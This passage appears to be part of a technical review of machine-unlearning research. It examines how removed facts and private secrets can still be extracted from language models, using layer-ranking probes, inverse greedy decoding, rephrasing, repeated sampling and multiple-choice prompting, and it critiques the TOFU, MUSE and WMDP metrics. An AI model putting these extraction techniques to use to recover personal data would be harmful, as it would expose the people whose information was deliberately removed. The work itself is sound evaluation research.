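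The head-projection test collects the most probable tokens from several layers, and the probability-delta test collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the head-projection test took the top four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, for a total of 20 candidates. A third test, which needs no access to the model's internals, rephrases the question in four ways and samples five answers to each.

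### Deleting one fact at a time from GPT-J

Patil and colleagues deleted facts one at a time, starting from the original model each time. They used 587 facts from the dataset CounterFact and 454 from zsRE, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Each answer was a single token that GPT-J produced correctly before the deletion.

The changes were made with two editing methods, ROME, which alters one weight matrix in layer 6, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over layers 5 to 7. Either method can be used with different objectives. One minimises the answer's probability at the output, much like the forget term of GradDiff. The entropy objective flattens the rankings in most of the later layers, including the output. The margin objective pushes the answer below the top few tokens in those same layers. The table gives the percentage of answers that each test recovered with 20 candidates.

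| Edit and objective | CounterFact: head projection | CounterFact: probability delta | CounterFact: rephrasing | zsRE: head projection | zsRE: probability delta | zsRE: rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, lower probability | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 41.4 | 43.8 | 15.6 |
| ROME, entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| ROME, margin | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 31.3 | 56.8 | 18.5 |
| MEMIT, lower probability | 39.2 | 46.2 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 22.2 |
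| MEMIT, entropy | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 | 39.9 | 38.1 | 29.7 |
| MEMIT, margin | 19.4 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 53.5 | 72.5 | 28.2 |

A failed run supplies the baseline. When Patil and colleagues tried the entropy objective with a third editing method, constrained fine-tuning, the answer's probability did not change at all. The tests then recovered 99.3%, 96.9% and 75.8% of the CounterFact answers, which is presumably what they would find in an unedited model. (The margin objective also had almost no effect with this method, so the settings are a likelier cause than the entropy loss.)

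The figure fell from 99.3% to 1.7% for ROME with the entropy objective. Nearly every answer had been in the top four of at least one of the five layers, and nearly all of them dropped out of the top four. Flattening therefore did not preserve the original order in those layers, although the derivation for free logits predicts that it would. ROME may fit that derivation especially poorly because it searches for a single new vector that changes all the logits together, but nobody has tested this explanation.

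The comparison also favours the entropy objective because that objective acts on the layers the test reads, while the other objective acts only on the output. The margin objective acts on the same layers without flattening the distribution. It reduced the head-projection figure to 4.4% on CounterFact, so most of the improvement there could come from covering the middle layers. On zsRE the figure was still 31.3%, and flattening made a clear additional difference.

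These figures are weak evidence of whether greedy decoding would still print the answer, because neither of the two internal tests includes the last layers. Patil and colleagues report that the entropy edit with ROME removed 99.73% of the answer's output probability on average. An answer that started at 30% would then have about 0.08% left. In a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, that is about 40 times an equal share, and the answer would still rank first if the rest of the distribution were flat.

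With MEMIT, the entropy objective had hardly any advantage over lowering the probability, at 34.2% against 39.2%. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it easier to attack, but also that the MEMIT edits may have been weaker. The second explanation fits their numbers, since MEMIT with entropy left 3.6% of the answer's original probability, about 13 times as much as ROME did, and did roughly half as much damage to related facts.

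Rephrasing the question recovered 27.9% of the answers after the entropy edit with ROME, slightly more than after the edit that lowered the probability. The flattening must have failed to carry over to many of the new wordings, because 20 samples from a flattened output would almost never have included the right token. Adding paraphrases to the edit didn't help unless the attack used exactly the same ones. Stronger edits did help, but they lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 percentage points.

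Results on other models were mixed. On Llama-2-7B, the head-projection test recovered 3.1% of answers after the entropy edit with ROME, compared with 15.9% after lowering the probability, but rephrasing recovered just over half after either edit. On GPT2-XL, the entropy edit cut head-projection recovery from 35.6% to 6.3%, but the probability-delta test still recovered about 41% after either edit.

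### Taking candidates from the bottom as well

While tuning their tests, Patil and colleagues tried candidates from the bottom of the rankings and found that candidates from the top worked better. They then used one configuration per model against every objective. Searching the bottom should help only against objectives that push the answer down the ranking, so using the same configuration for all objectives could easily have hidden that benefit.

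Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, made the bottom of the ranking part of the standard test. Their logit-lens test takes the top $k$ and bottom $k$ tokens from every layer, usually with $k = 100$. They applied it to email addresses and web addresses that models had memorised in pretraining, and to synthetic social security numbers taught by fine-tuning. Every method had to remove the two rarest tokens from each secret, such as "wis" and "avid" in "lewis.david@email.com".

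Instead of counting successes, they use a capped rank score. For a token $t$ at rank $r_t$,

$$\text{Score@}k(t) = \begin{cases} r_t/k & \text{if } r_t < k \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At each layer, a secret gets the higher score of its two tokens, because an attacker needs both. Its final score is the lowest from any layer. On a scale of 0 to 100, a secret whose tokens rank 4th and 37th scores 37, and one with a token outside the top 100 scores 100. The formula measures only the distance from the top, so it is unclear how a token at the very bottom would score.

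REVS also introduces a removal method of the same name, which chooses a rank for the token directly. The method looks for neurons that are strongly active on the prompt and that promote the unwanted token. A neuron here is a column of one of the layer's weight matrices, and multiplying it by $U$ produces a ranking of the vocabulary, as it does for a hidden vector. REVS lowers the token's logit in that ranking and converts the result back into a column of weights. Because the conversion is inexact, it repeats these steps until the token reaches the chosen rank. On Llama-3-8B, the target was a rank between about 500 and 1,000 in the layer's output, a range that neither end of the search covers.

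This table gives the logit-lens scores for $k = 100$. Higher scores mean the secret was harder to find. The gradient ascent method limits how far each weight can move, and this version of negative preference optimization adds a term that keeps the model's other outputs stable.

| Method | Security numbers, Llama-3-8B | Emails, Llama-3-8B | Web addresses, Llama-3-8B | Security numbers, GPT-J | Emails, GPT-J |
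|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, constrained | 63.9 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 71.0 | 20.3 |
| MEMIT, lower probability | 30.7 | 63.6 | 34.4 | 97.5 | 79.6 |
| Entropy | 5.2 | 69.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 35.0 |
| Margin | 3.1 | 64.3 | 26.3 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 38.8 | 24.3 | 11.0 | 52.6 | 26.3 |
| RMU | 13.5 | 15.1 | 12.2 | 19.9 | 15.9 |
| REVS | 98.9 | 59.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 81.1 |

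On the social security numbers, the entropy method left Llama-3-8B with a score of 5.2. No secret can score above 100, so at most about one number in 20 had a token outside the top 100, and typical ranks must have been in single figures. The numbers are random, so an oracle model's score can be estimated. Llama-3's tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of up to three digits, so a model that had never seen a number would have about a thousand options for each full group and would usually score well above 90. By comparison, the entropy method had removed very little. Yet greedy decoding also stopped reproducing most of the numbers that the model was supposed to keep. The edit seems to have moved the correct tokens for all of the numbers slightly down the ranking, enough that they no longer came first.

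On Llama-3-8B, the wider search gave the same score as searching only the top 100 of the output in 20 of the 21 combinations of method and dataset. If the scoring counts tokens at the bottom, gradient ascent had not pushed the secrets into the last 100 places of a vocabulary of 128,256. That fits the expectation that a token would first have to fall below thousands of junk tokens, and this version of gradient ascent took only ten steps under a tight limit. On GPT-J, the wider search reduced the email score of REVS from 97.2 to 81.1 and that of MEMIT from 88.2 to 79.6, though the published scores don't show whether the leak came from a middle layer or from the bottom of a ranking.

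High scores on two other tests in the study are weaker evidence of resistance than they appear. A test based on changes between layers gave the unedited Llama-3-8B a resistance score of 96.8 on the social security numbers, because the test couldn't extract them even before unlearning. Inserting spaces into the prompt gave 92.1 for the same reason. Ashuach and colleagues average these scores with the logit-lens score, which makes every method look more resistant on that dataset than it does on the logit lens alone.

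### Why the entropy results disagree

Both studies tested GPT-J, but the entropy objective was the best defence against the internal tests in the first study and one of the weaker ones in the second. Ashuach and colleagues appear to have run the entropy, margin and lower-probability objectives with the same kind of multi-layer edit, and they scored all three on the same secrets. Entropy scored about 33 and 35, while the other two scored around 80 or higher. This is the best evidence in either study that flattening the output distribution leaves an answer closer to the top of the ranking than pushing the answer down does.

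Part of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. A test that takes the top four tokens from each layer would miss an answer at rank 33 in every layer, but that answer would score only 33 out of 100 on the capped rank score. So the same ranking could produce both sets of results. But the difference in scoring can't explain why the entropy method did worse than the others within Ashuach and colleagues' own comparison.

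Patil and colleagues tested the effect of the editing method directly by running the same objective on the same facts with both ROME and MEMIT. The change from 1.7% to 34.2% is large enough to account for much of the gap between the studies. The comparison doesn't separate the number of edited layers from the strength of the edit, so we know that the choice of method matters but not why.

The number of deletions also differs. Patil and colleagues removed one fact per model, whereas Ashuach and colleagues removed either 50 email addresses or half of the social security numbers before testing. They varied the number of secrets for REVS, constrained gradient ascent and MEMIT, and all three did worse on emails as the number grew. They did not vary it for the entropy method, so that method's sensitivity to the number of edits is a conjecture. The number of edits also can't explain the difference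 between 5.2 and 69.8 on Llama-3-8B, because the dataset with the lower score had fewer distinct secrets to remove.

Tuning is a more promising explanation for that difference. On the same social security numbers, the margin objective scored only 3.1, even though it is designed to push the answer out of the top 100, so the training was probably too weak to have much effect. The learning rate for the entropy method on this dataset was about 25 times lower on Llama-3-8B than on GPT-J, where the score was 32.9. The web addresses also provide some indirect evidence, because Ashuach and colleagues reused the settings chosen for emails. The entropy score fell from 69.8 to 32.9, and the scores for MEMIT and the margin objective fell by similar amounts. But the secrets were different too, and no experiment varies the tuning alone.

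The vanishing gradient of the entropy loss may also have played a part. The models had memorised the social security numbers word for word, so they may have been nearly certain of them, while Patil and colleagues accepted facts to which GPT-J gave a probability of only 2%. If so, the entropy loss would have had a much smaller gradient on the social security numbers than on those facts. Neither study reports results by initial probability, which would be the obvious way to check.

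### How often the answer ranks last

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures something very close to how often the correct token comes last, a frequency that none of the results above include. The researchers invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models reproduced every answer exactly, then made the models forget one attribute of a few people at a time.

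Their test, restricted inverse greedy decoding, reverses greedy decoding and applies it only to tokens that make sense:

$$v_t = \arg\min_{v \in \tilde{V}_t} P(v \mid q, v_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question together with the start of the answer, and $v_{<t}$ is the characters already chosen. The set $\tilde{V}_t$ contains only the characters that could come next. For a Canadian postcode, the set alternates between the alphabet and the ten digits, starting with the alphabet. This restriction removes the junk tokens that make the bottom of a full vocabulary hard to search. For blood types, the test computes the probability of each of the eight possible answers and picks the lowest.

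The clearest result came from gradient ascent combined with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. When asked for a forgotten postcode, the unlearned DeepSeek model produced nonsense, with an error score of 100%. Picking the least probable character at each step reduced the error to about 3%. Since the score counts wrong characters, the correct character ranked last among the allowed ones about 97% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. GradDiff and plain gradient ascent showed the same pattern on all four attributes, though it was weaker in some cases.

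A control shows that the test does not find answers in just any model. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of DeepSeek-7B on everything except the forget set. Choosing the least probable option did not change this copy's error for postcodes and social insurance numbers, raised it slightly for years of birth, and lowered it slightly for blood types.

This confirms the worst-ranked token problem for GradDiff under conditions that favour extraction, since the models had learned the facts by fine-tuning and the attacker knew the format of the answer. The postcode result rests on only five people, with four wordings of each question. Hu and colleagues also found that learning rates that resisted the test usually damaged the model's general usefulness, while those that preserved it tended to leave recoverable traces. They did not test an entropy objective, and there appears to be no published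 count of how often the correct token ranks last in the vocabulary.

GradDiff's retain term does not prevent the problem. According to *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the term eventually stops the correct token from falling, but evidently the token can drop below all the plausible alternatives first.

Hu and colleagues found that negative preference optimization forgot less, with an error of only 55% on years of birth, so they searched from the top of the ranking instead. Taking the most probable allowed character recovered little more. For postcodes and social insurance numbers, they then kept the $N$ most probable sequences, a candidate set in the sense of Patil and colleagues. The best of these was closer to the truth than the best of $N$ random guesses. The answers were apparently somewhere between the two ends of the ranking, as one would expect of a method that follows the path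 of gradient ascent more slowly.

A longer or stronger run can still move the correct answers to the bottom of the ranking. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) turned 84 of the TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions, applied negative preference optimization, and then picked the least likely option for each question. This worked well when the lowest option probability was extremely small, and less well otherwise, so someone who didn't know the answers could use that probability to judge when to trust the method. The correct options were paraphrases of the original answers, so the training had suppressed their meaning as well as their exact wording.

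Training a model to refuse has the opposite result. Hu and colleagues taught models to answer questions about the forgotten people with phrases such as "I don't know". This made the refusal the most probable output but left the order of the answers below it unchanged. When they restricted the choice to valid answers and took the most probable one, the error on years of birth fell from 82% to 3%.

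### Identifying what a model was made to forget

All of these tests assume that the attacker knows which questions to ask. Research on image classifiers suggests that an attacker can sometimes learn this from the model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten-class classifiers that had forgotten one or three classes. For each class, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the image until the model was as confident as possible that it belonged to that class. The resulting images still looked like noise to a person. The model became very confident for retained classes, but its confidence stayed unusually low for forgotten ones.

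One test flags a class as forgotten if its highest probability falls too far below the average for all classes. With full access to the model and one forgotten class, the test gave the correct result for 98.5% of classes, averaged across four datasets and five unlearning methods. With access only to the model's output probabilities, it gave the correct result for 77.8%.

Zheng and colleagues compare these figures with a random baseline of 50%, which is too low. If one class in ten is missing, always answering that nothing is missing will be right for about 90% of the classes. The attack with full access clearly beats 90%, but the attack without it does worse. With three forgotten classes, the same answer would score 70%, compared with 91.2% and 75.9% for the two attacks.

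Low confidence reveals a forgotten class for a different reason than a low rank reveals a forgotten answer. With full access and one missing class, the attack was right for 99.8% of classes on models retrained from scratch, but for only 92.5% after gradient ascent. A retrained model has no residue of the class, so the attack detects a gap in the model's knowledge. An unlearning method that perfectly imitated an oracle model would leave the same gap. In a language model, an attacker could use such a gap at most to learn which questions to ask, and would have to get the answers from a ranking that still depends on them.

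## Benchmark evaluations of unlearned models

Most published results on unlearning come from benchmarks, which reduce a model's outputs to a few scores instead of searching its rankings. Many of these scores are based on the model's greedy answer. In TOFU, the model answers a question by greedy decoding, and ROUGE measures how much of the true answer's wording appears in the reply. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies ROUGE to models that had to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, and scores both their continuations of a passage and their answers to questions about the text.

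Like the early tests of forgetting, these scores depend only on the rank-1 token at each position, so they could detect the failure predicted for MaxEnt but not the one predicted for GradDiff. Word overlap can also give a wrong answer a high score. *Leak@k* includes the reply that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy", which scores 0.8 out of 1 because only the genre is wrong.

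### What accuracy below chance reveals

Multiple-choice tests come closer to measuring the ranking, because an evaluator can compare the model's scores for all the options. With four options, an uninformed model averages 25% if the questions contain no clues. On 100 questions, it would get five or fewer right less than one time in a million. A score of 5% therefore shows that the model's choices still depend on the correct answers.

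It does not show that the correct option ranks last. In the other 95% of cases that option could be second, third or fourth. If these cases spread evenly, each rank gets 31.7%, and someone who always chose the last option would score only about 32%. Let $q_r$ be the share of questions on which the correct option has rank $r$. If all four options are equally likely beforehand, naming the answer takes two bits of information, and the ranking supplies on average

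$$I = 2 + \sum_{r=1}^{4} q_r \log_2 q_r$$

The table gives this amount for some possible patterns.

| Share of correct options at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Score from choosing the first | Score from choosing the last | Information in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| 5%, 31.7%, 31.7%, 31.7% | 5% | 31.7% | 0.21 bits |
| 5%, 45%, 45%, 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.53 bits |
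| 5%, 5%, 5%, 85% | 5% | 85% | 1.15 bits |
| 25%, 0%, 0%, 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.19 bits |

The bottom row reveals the most about the correct answers, even though its accuracy is at chance. GradDiff could produce a similar pattern by leaving a quarter of the correct answers in first place and pushing the rest to last. An evaluator who has computed all four option scores could report how often the correct option takes each rank without running the model again, but none of the benchmark results below include that count.

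A simpler explanation for very low scores is often that the model doesn't choose an option. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other text. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 71.0% to 3.0%. But it scored 59.4% on the questions it answered, so it must have answered only about one in twenty. Those questions may have been unusually easy, but the model was clearly not avoiding the correct options. When Doshi and Stickland translated the questions into Hindi, it answered about three quarters of them and got 48.6% of those right.

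Their selection rule may have encouraged this. They looked for a saved model that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject and had adequate general ability. An uninformed model that always picks an option would rarely score below 20% on a large test, so the rule tends to select models that often fail to answer or that avoid the correct option.

### Generated answers and option scores on WMDP

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared generated answers with option scores on the same biology questions. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They also rephrased the questions as conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms, or added unrelated English, Latin or Hindi text before them.

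The generated-answer evaluation accepted the model's next token only if it was exactly A, B, C or D, and gave any other output a score of 25%. The option-score evaluation used the letter with the highest logit among those four as the answer, even if the model would have output something else.

The original Zephyr model scored 66.5%. After RMU, only 40% of its outputs were valid letters, and about 40% of those were correct. After another method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), 90% of outputs were valid and about 30% of the answers were correct. Both models had an overall accuracy of about 30%, but for different reasons.

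Doshi and Stickland reported only 14.6% for a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU, but the apparent conflict arises because they counted non-answers as wrong. Their model answered about 37% of the questions and got 39.1% of those right, so scoring each non-answer as 25% would have raised its total to 30%. This scoring choice alone can determine whether a model appears to be at chance or far below it.

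The rephrased prompts worked mainly against ELM, which had preserved the Zephyr model's general abilities. Hindi filler text raised that model's accuracy to 57.3%. Accuracy changed little for RMU, PullBack & proJect, and representation rerouting, which also preserved general ability. It was also stable for GradDiff, tamper attack resistance, representation noising, and RMU with adversarial training, but these four methods reduced general ability. Jang, Hossain and colleagues suspect that this broader damage accounts for some of the four methods' apparent robustness.

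Option scores and generated answers agreed closely across the tests. The researchers conclude from this that refusals or odd formatting were not hiding the models' knowledge. The agreement is good evidence against the pattern Hu and colleagues found in models trained to say "I don't know", where the correct letter ranked just below a refusal. It does little to rule out the worst-ranked token problem, because both measures only test whether the correct letter ranks first. If GradDiff had put the correct letter last among the four, both measures would have been zero and would still have agreed.

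### TOFU's comparison of true and false answers

TOFU's truth ratio compares a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer with five false answers $\hat a_i$ that keep the same form. For the question about Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase reads "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the false answers replaces the genre with "Romance". The ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

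where $q$ is the question and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents correct for length. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording.

A ratio below 1 means that the true answer is more probable than the average false one. A uniform output distribution gives exactly 1, and a model trained so far away from the true answer that it becomes less probable than the average false one gives more than 1. Unlike ROUGE, the ratio can therefore show that forgetting has gone too far. But when Maini and colleagues plot the ratio during unlearning, they label higher values on the forget set as better, which would count excessive forgetting as progress.

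Their main measure, forget quality, corrects for this by comparing the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forget set. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the truth ratios of the two models, based on the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \sup_x \,\big|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{retain-only}}(x)\big|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test. A low value means that the unlearned model is distinguishable from the retain-only model, whether it favours true answers too much or too little. When the task was to forget two authors, GradDiff and the other three methods all stayed below 0.05, even after ten passes. With larger forget sets, some models did reach high values, but they had become useless for other tasks. GradDiff's forget quality first rose as general ability collapsed, then declined as that ability partly recovered. Because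 the p-value has no direction, it can't show whether the decline occurred because the model was favouring true answers again or because it now favoured them less than the retain-only model did.

The truth ratio also hides much of the ranking. Suppose the true answer has a length-corrected probability of 0.10. If all five false answers have 0.11, the true answer ranks last of six. If one false answer has 0.51 and the other four have 0.01 each, the true answer ranks second. The ratio is 1.1 in both cases.

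The length correction is another weakness. If two ten-token answers differ in a single token, and the correct token is a thousand times less probable than its replacement, the ratio is only about 2. If the correct token is 7% more probable, as the average loss of the MaxEnt model on Korean suggested, the ratio is 0.993, although greedy decoding would still choose the correct token every time. A nearly flat model would probably get a low forget quality anyway, because its ratios would cluster around 1 while those of a retain-only model vary widely. This lack of variation would lower the score whether or not the original ranking survived.

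### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

*MUSE* tests whether someone could tell that a text had been in the training data. Such membership inference tests usually rely on loss, since models tend to have a lower loss on texts they have trained on. Lee, Huang and colleagues use a variant called Min-K% Prob, which considers only the least probable tokens in each text. They compare the forget set with similar texts that the model has never seen, and define

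$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Judging by the reported signs of the score, AUC is the probability that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. For a retrained model, AUC is about 0.5. A good score is close to zero. The score is negative, at worst −1, if unlearning has hardly raised the loss, because texts from the forget set still look more familiar than unseen ones. It is positive, up to about +1, if unlearning has made the loss abnormally high.

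Only one of the eight methods tested on models with 7 billion parameters avoided severe leakage by this measure. Negative preference optimization was among the best at preventing the model from reproducing the text or answering questions about it, but it often leaked whether the text had been in the training data.

The score accounts for the possibility that a model forgets too much, but it is based on loss, so it doesn't show where the correct token ranks. Suppose GradDiff raises the loss on every forgotten article to 35, while MaxEnt raises it to just below the loss of a uniform distribution. If unseen articles keep an ordinary loss, AUC is 1 in both cases and both models get the maximum score. Yet the correct tokens could be at the bottom of the GradDiff model's ranking and at the top of the MaxEnt model's. A high score does mean that an attacker could identify which texts the developer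 had tried to remove.

Two studies have tested the evaluation scores themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) used more than 450 models to check whether scores distinguish models trained on the forget set from models that were not, and whether the scores hold up after further changes to a model. Truth ratio distinguished the models very well but held up less well after changes. Scores based on membership inference were also accurate but fragile. Extraction strength was the most reliable score.

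*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated this comparison for 20 scores. Truth ratio got 0.947 out of 1 for telling the two kinds of model apart and 0.379 for robustness. Compressing the models to lower numerical precision barely affected it (0.996), but it did badly when they were briefly retrained (0.234). Extraction strength got 0.891 for telling the models apart and 0.859 for robustness.

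These rankings of scores provide little evidence about answers at the bottom of a model's ranking. The models used for the accuracy check had either learned the answers normally or never seen them, so none had been trained to avoid them. Extraction strength, the score with the best record, also relies on greedy continuations, so it would miss an answer that always ranks last.

### Sampling many answers

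Ordinary users often get sampled answers, and they can ask the same question repeatedly. *Leak@k* measures the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers. If $S_j$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how fully answer $j$ discloses the truth, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

The researchers drew 200 answers to each question and used all of them to estimate the value for smaller $k$, which gives more stable results than drawing $k$ answers once. With a score of 0 or 1, and $c$ revealing answers among $n$ samples, the estimate for one question is

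$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The evaluations used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, Llama-2-7B on the news articles from MUSE, and Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions. The methods included GradDiff, RMU, and negative preference optimization (NPO) and several of its variants. On TOFU, a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the true one, which avoids the problem with scoring by word overlap. The table gives the percentage of revealing answers when the model had to forget 20 authors. Sampling used the model's unmodified probabilities.

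| Model | Greedy answer | One sample | Best of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3 | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 8.3 | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 29.5 | 26.1 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 9.5 | 10.9 | 55.2 |
| RULE-GradDiff | not reported | 0.1 | 4.1 |

GradDiff removed little in this run. Its figures are close to the original model's at every number of samples, so many correct answers must still have been near the top of the ranking. This is another published run that stopped long before the correct tokens could reach the bottom.

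Repeated sampling needs a baseline because even the retrained model, which was never trained on the 20 authors, answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. The evidence that GradDiff retained knowledge is therefore the gap of 21 percentage points between its 83.5% and the retrained model's score. The same baseline matters for one of the examples in *Leak@k*. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. With greedy decoding, the GradDiff model gave an irrelevant sentence about the BBC, but "669" appeared in one of its 64 samples and in one of the retrained model's 64 samples.

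An average can hide the effects of sampling. The researchers divided the 400 questions by whether the greedy answer from an unlearned model (the NPO model, judging from the figures) was revealing. Where the greedy answer was safe, 10.7% of the samples were revealing, and where it was revealing, only 62.4% were. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the overall share of revealing answers rose only from 19% with greedy decoding to 20.5% with sampling.

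*Leak@k* also proposes a remedy called RULE, which repeatedly samples answers from the partly unlearned model, adds the revealing ones to the forget set and trains again. RULE-GradDiff uses the GradDiff loss. The paper presents its score of 4.1% as near-complete forgetting, but the retrained model scores 62.2%. A model that simply lacked the answers would guess right much more often than RULE-GradDiff does. RULE-GradDiff may therefore have learned to avoid the answers, and avoidance makes an answer readable from the bottom of a ranking. It may also have stopped giving answers of the right kind, which would lower the score without revealing anything. Scoring a few true and false options for each question would distinguish these explanations.

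Leakage depended on the sampling settings. The researchers varied temperature and top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. On TOFU, taking more samples produced almost no extra leakage at a temperature of 1 with $p = 0.2$, but much more at a temperature of 0.2 with $p = 1$. With $p = 0.2$, the top-ranked token is the only candidate whenever it has at least 20% of the probability, so at most positions sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token.

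Drawing 128 unmodified samples would not reveal either of the failures predicted for GradDiff and MaxEnt, because in both cases the correct token is too improbable to be sampled, even if a flattened model still ranks it first. *Leak@k* detects answers that are no longer ranked first but still have a noticeable probability.

Results on the news articles resembled those on TOFU. GradDiff's score, based on word overlap, rose from 0.22 with one sample to 0.93 with 128, compared with 0.38 and 0.97 before unlearning. On WMDP, NPO's accuracy stayed at 26% regardless of the number of samples. A model that guessed at random each time would find nearly every answer in 128 attempts, so this model's choices hardly varied. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94.2% of the time, a strong preference that its accuracy near 25% on the original four options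 had concealed.

### Flattening multiple-choice options

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, distinguish removing a fact from obfuscation, which hides it among false ones. For instance, an obfuscated model has learned the false claim that someone was born in New York but still connects the person to their true birthplace. A multiple-choice question that includes the true birthplace may then recover it.

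Their own method, DF-MCQ, flattens the model's choice among the options of multiple-choice questions. If $c$ is an option letter and $X_i$ a question about the person to be forgotten, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c \mid X_i)\,\|\,U\big)$$

where $U$ gives every option the same probability. This is the entropy loss of MaxEnt applied to a few letters instead of the whole vocabulary. A second term keeps the model's choices on questions about other people close to the original ones. Sun and colleagues had the model write 20 passages about each person and generated 300 to 400 questions from them. They did not need to know the correct options, since the loss treats all options alike.

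Sun and colleagues tested DF-MCQ on ten real people, making the model forget two at a time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then refused to answer 92.72% of open questions about the forgotten people, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 88.17%. With WHP+, an obfuscation method that trains the model on passages about other people with the names replaced, the two models refused 9.23% and 12.26%, respectively. DF-MCQ's high rates are partly a result of tuning, because Sun and colleagues adjusted its learning rate until the model refused. Refusal rates also don't measure how a model ranks the answers below the refusal.

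Their multiple-choice results bear more directly on the ranking. There were five options, so chance is 20% and the maximum entropy is 1.61.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Accuracy on forgotten people | Entropy over the five options | Accuracy on related facts to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.26% | 0.18 | 76.73% |
| WHP+ | 36.73% | 1.10 | 73.08% |
| DF-MCQ | 18.86% | 1.61 | 63.19% |

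As in the example with four nearly equal tokens, entropy alone could not show whether the original order survived. Even if the correct option ranked first every time with 23% of the probability, the entropy could still round to 1.61. But if the original order had survived, the model's accuracy would still have been about 74%, and it was instead indistinguishable from guessing. This is strong evidence that flattening can remove the correct option's lead, as the arithmetic experiment of Lee, Foote and colleagues also suggested.

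A bias toward certain letters could hide a surviving order among the options. Suppose that training leaves the model with a slight bias toward "B". "B" would then rank first on every question, and accuracy would be about 20% even if the correct option always had a small advantage. Averaging the scores over different arrangements of the same options would cancel the bias and reveal the advantage. Sun and colleagues mention that the probabilities are equal only up to certain priors, but they do not report such a test. They also do not compare the probabilities of written-out answers with refusals excluded.

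Answers to yes-or-no questions are weak evidence that some of the ranking remains after unlearning. Sun and colleagues instructed the model to answer "yes" or "no", and after DF-MCQ the entropy was 0.64 to 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69. The model said "yes" to 77.6% of true statements but only to 58.1% and 65.5% of two sets of false ones. However, there were only 23 true statements, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. In another test, the model said "yes" to about 75% of false statements based on the wrong options from training. These results could simply reflect a tendency to agree.

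The same questions show why an evaluation needs false statements. The WHP+ model answered "yes" to every true statement, as the original model did, but it also answered "yes" to every false one, so its correct answers do not show that it retained the facts.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, combine a similar question format with a measure of confidence. They ask whether a fact is true, offer the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and count the fact as known only if "Yes" is the most probable option and the entropy is at most 1 bit. This rule would miss both predicted failures. A flattened model could give "Yes" 36% and the others 32% each, so "Yes" would still rank first but the entropy would exceed the limit. A model that GradDiff had taught to answer "No" confidently to true statements would also count as having forgotten them, although its answers would reveal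 the facts.

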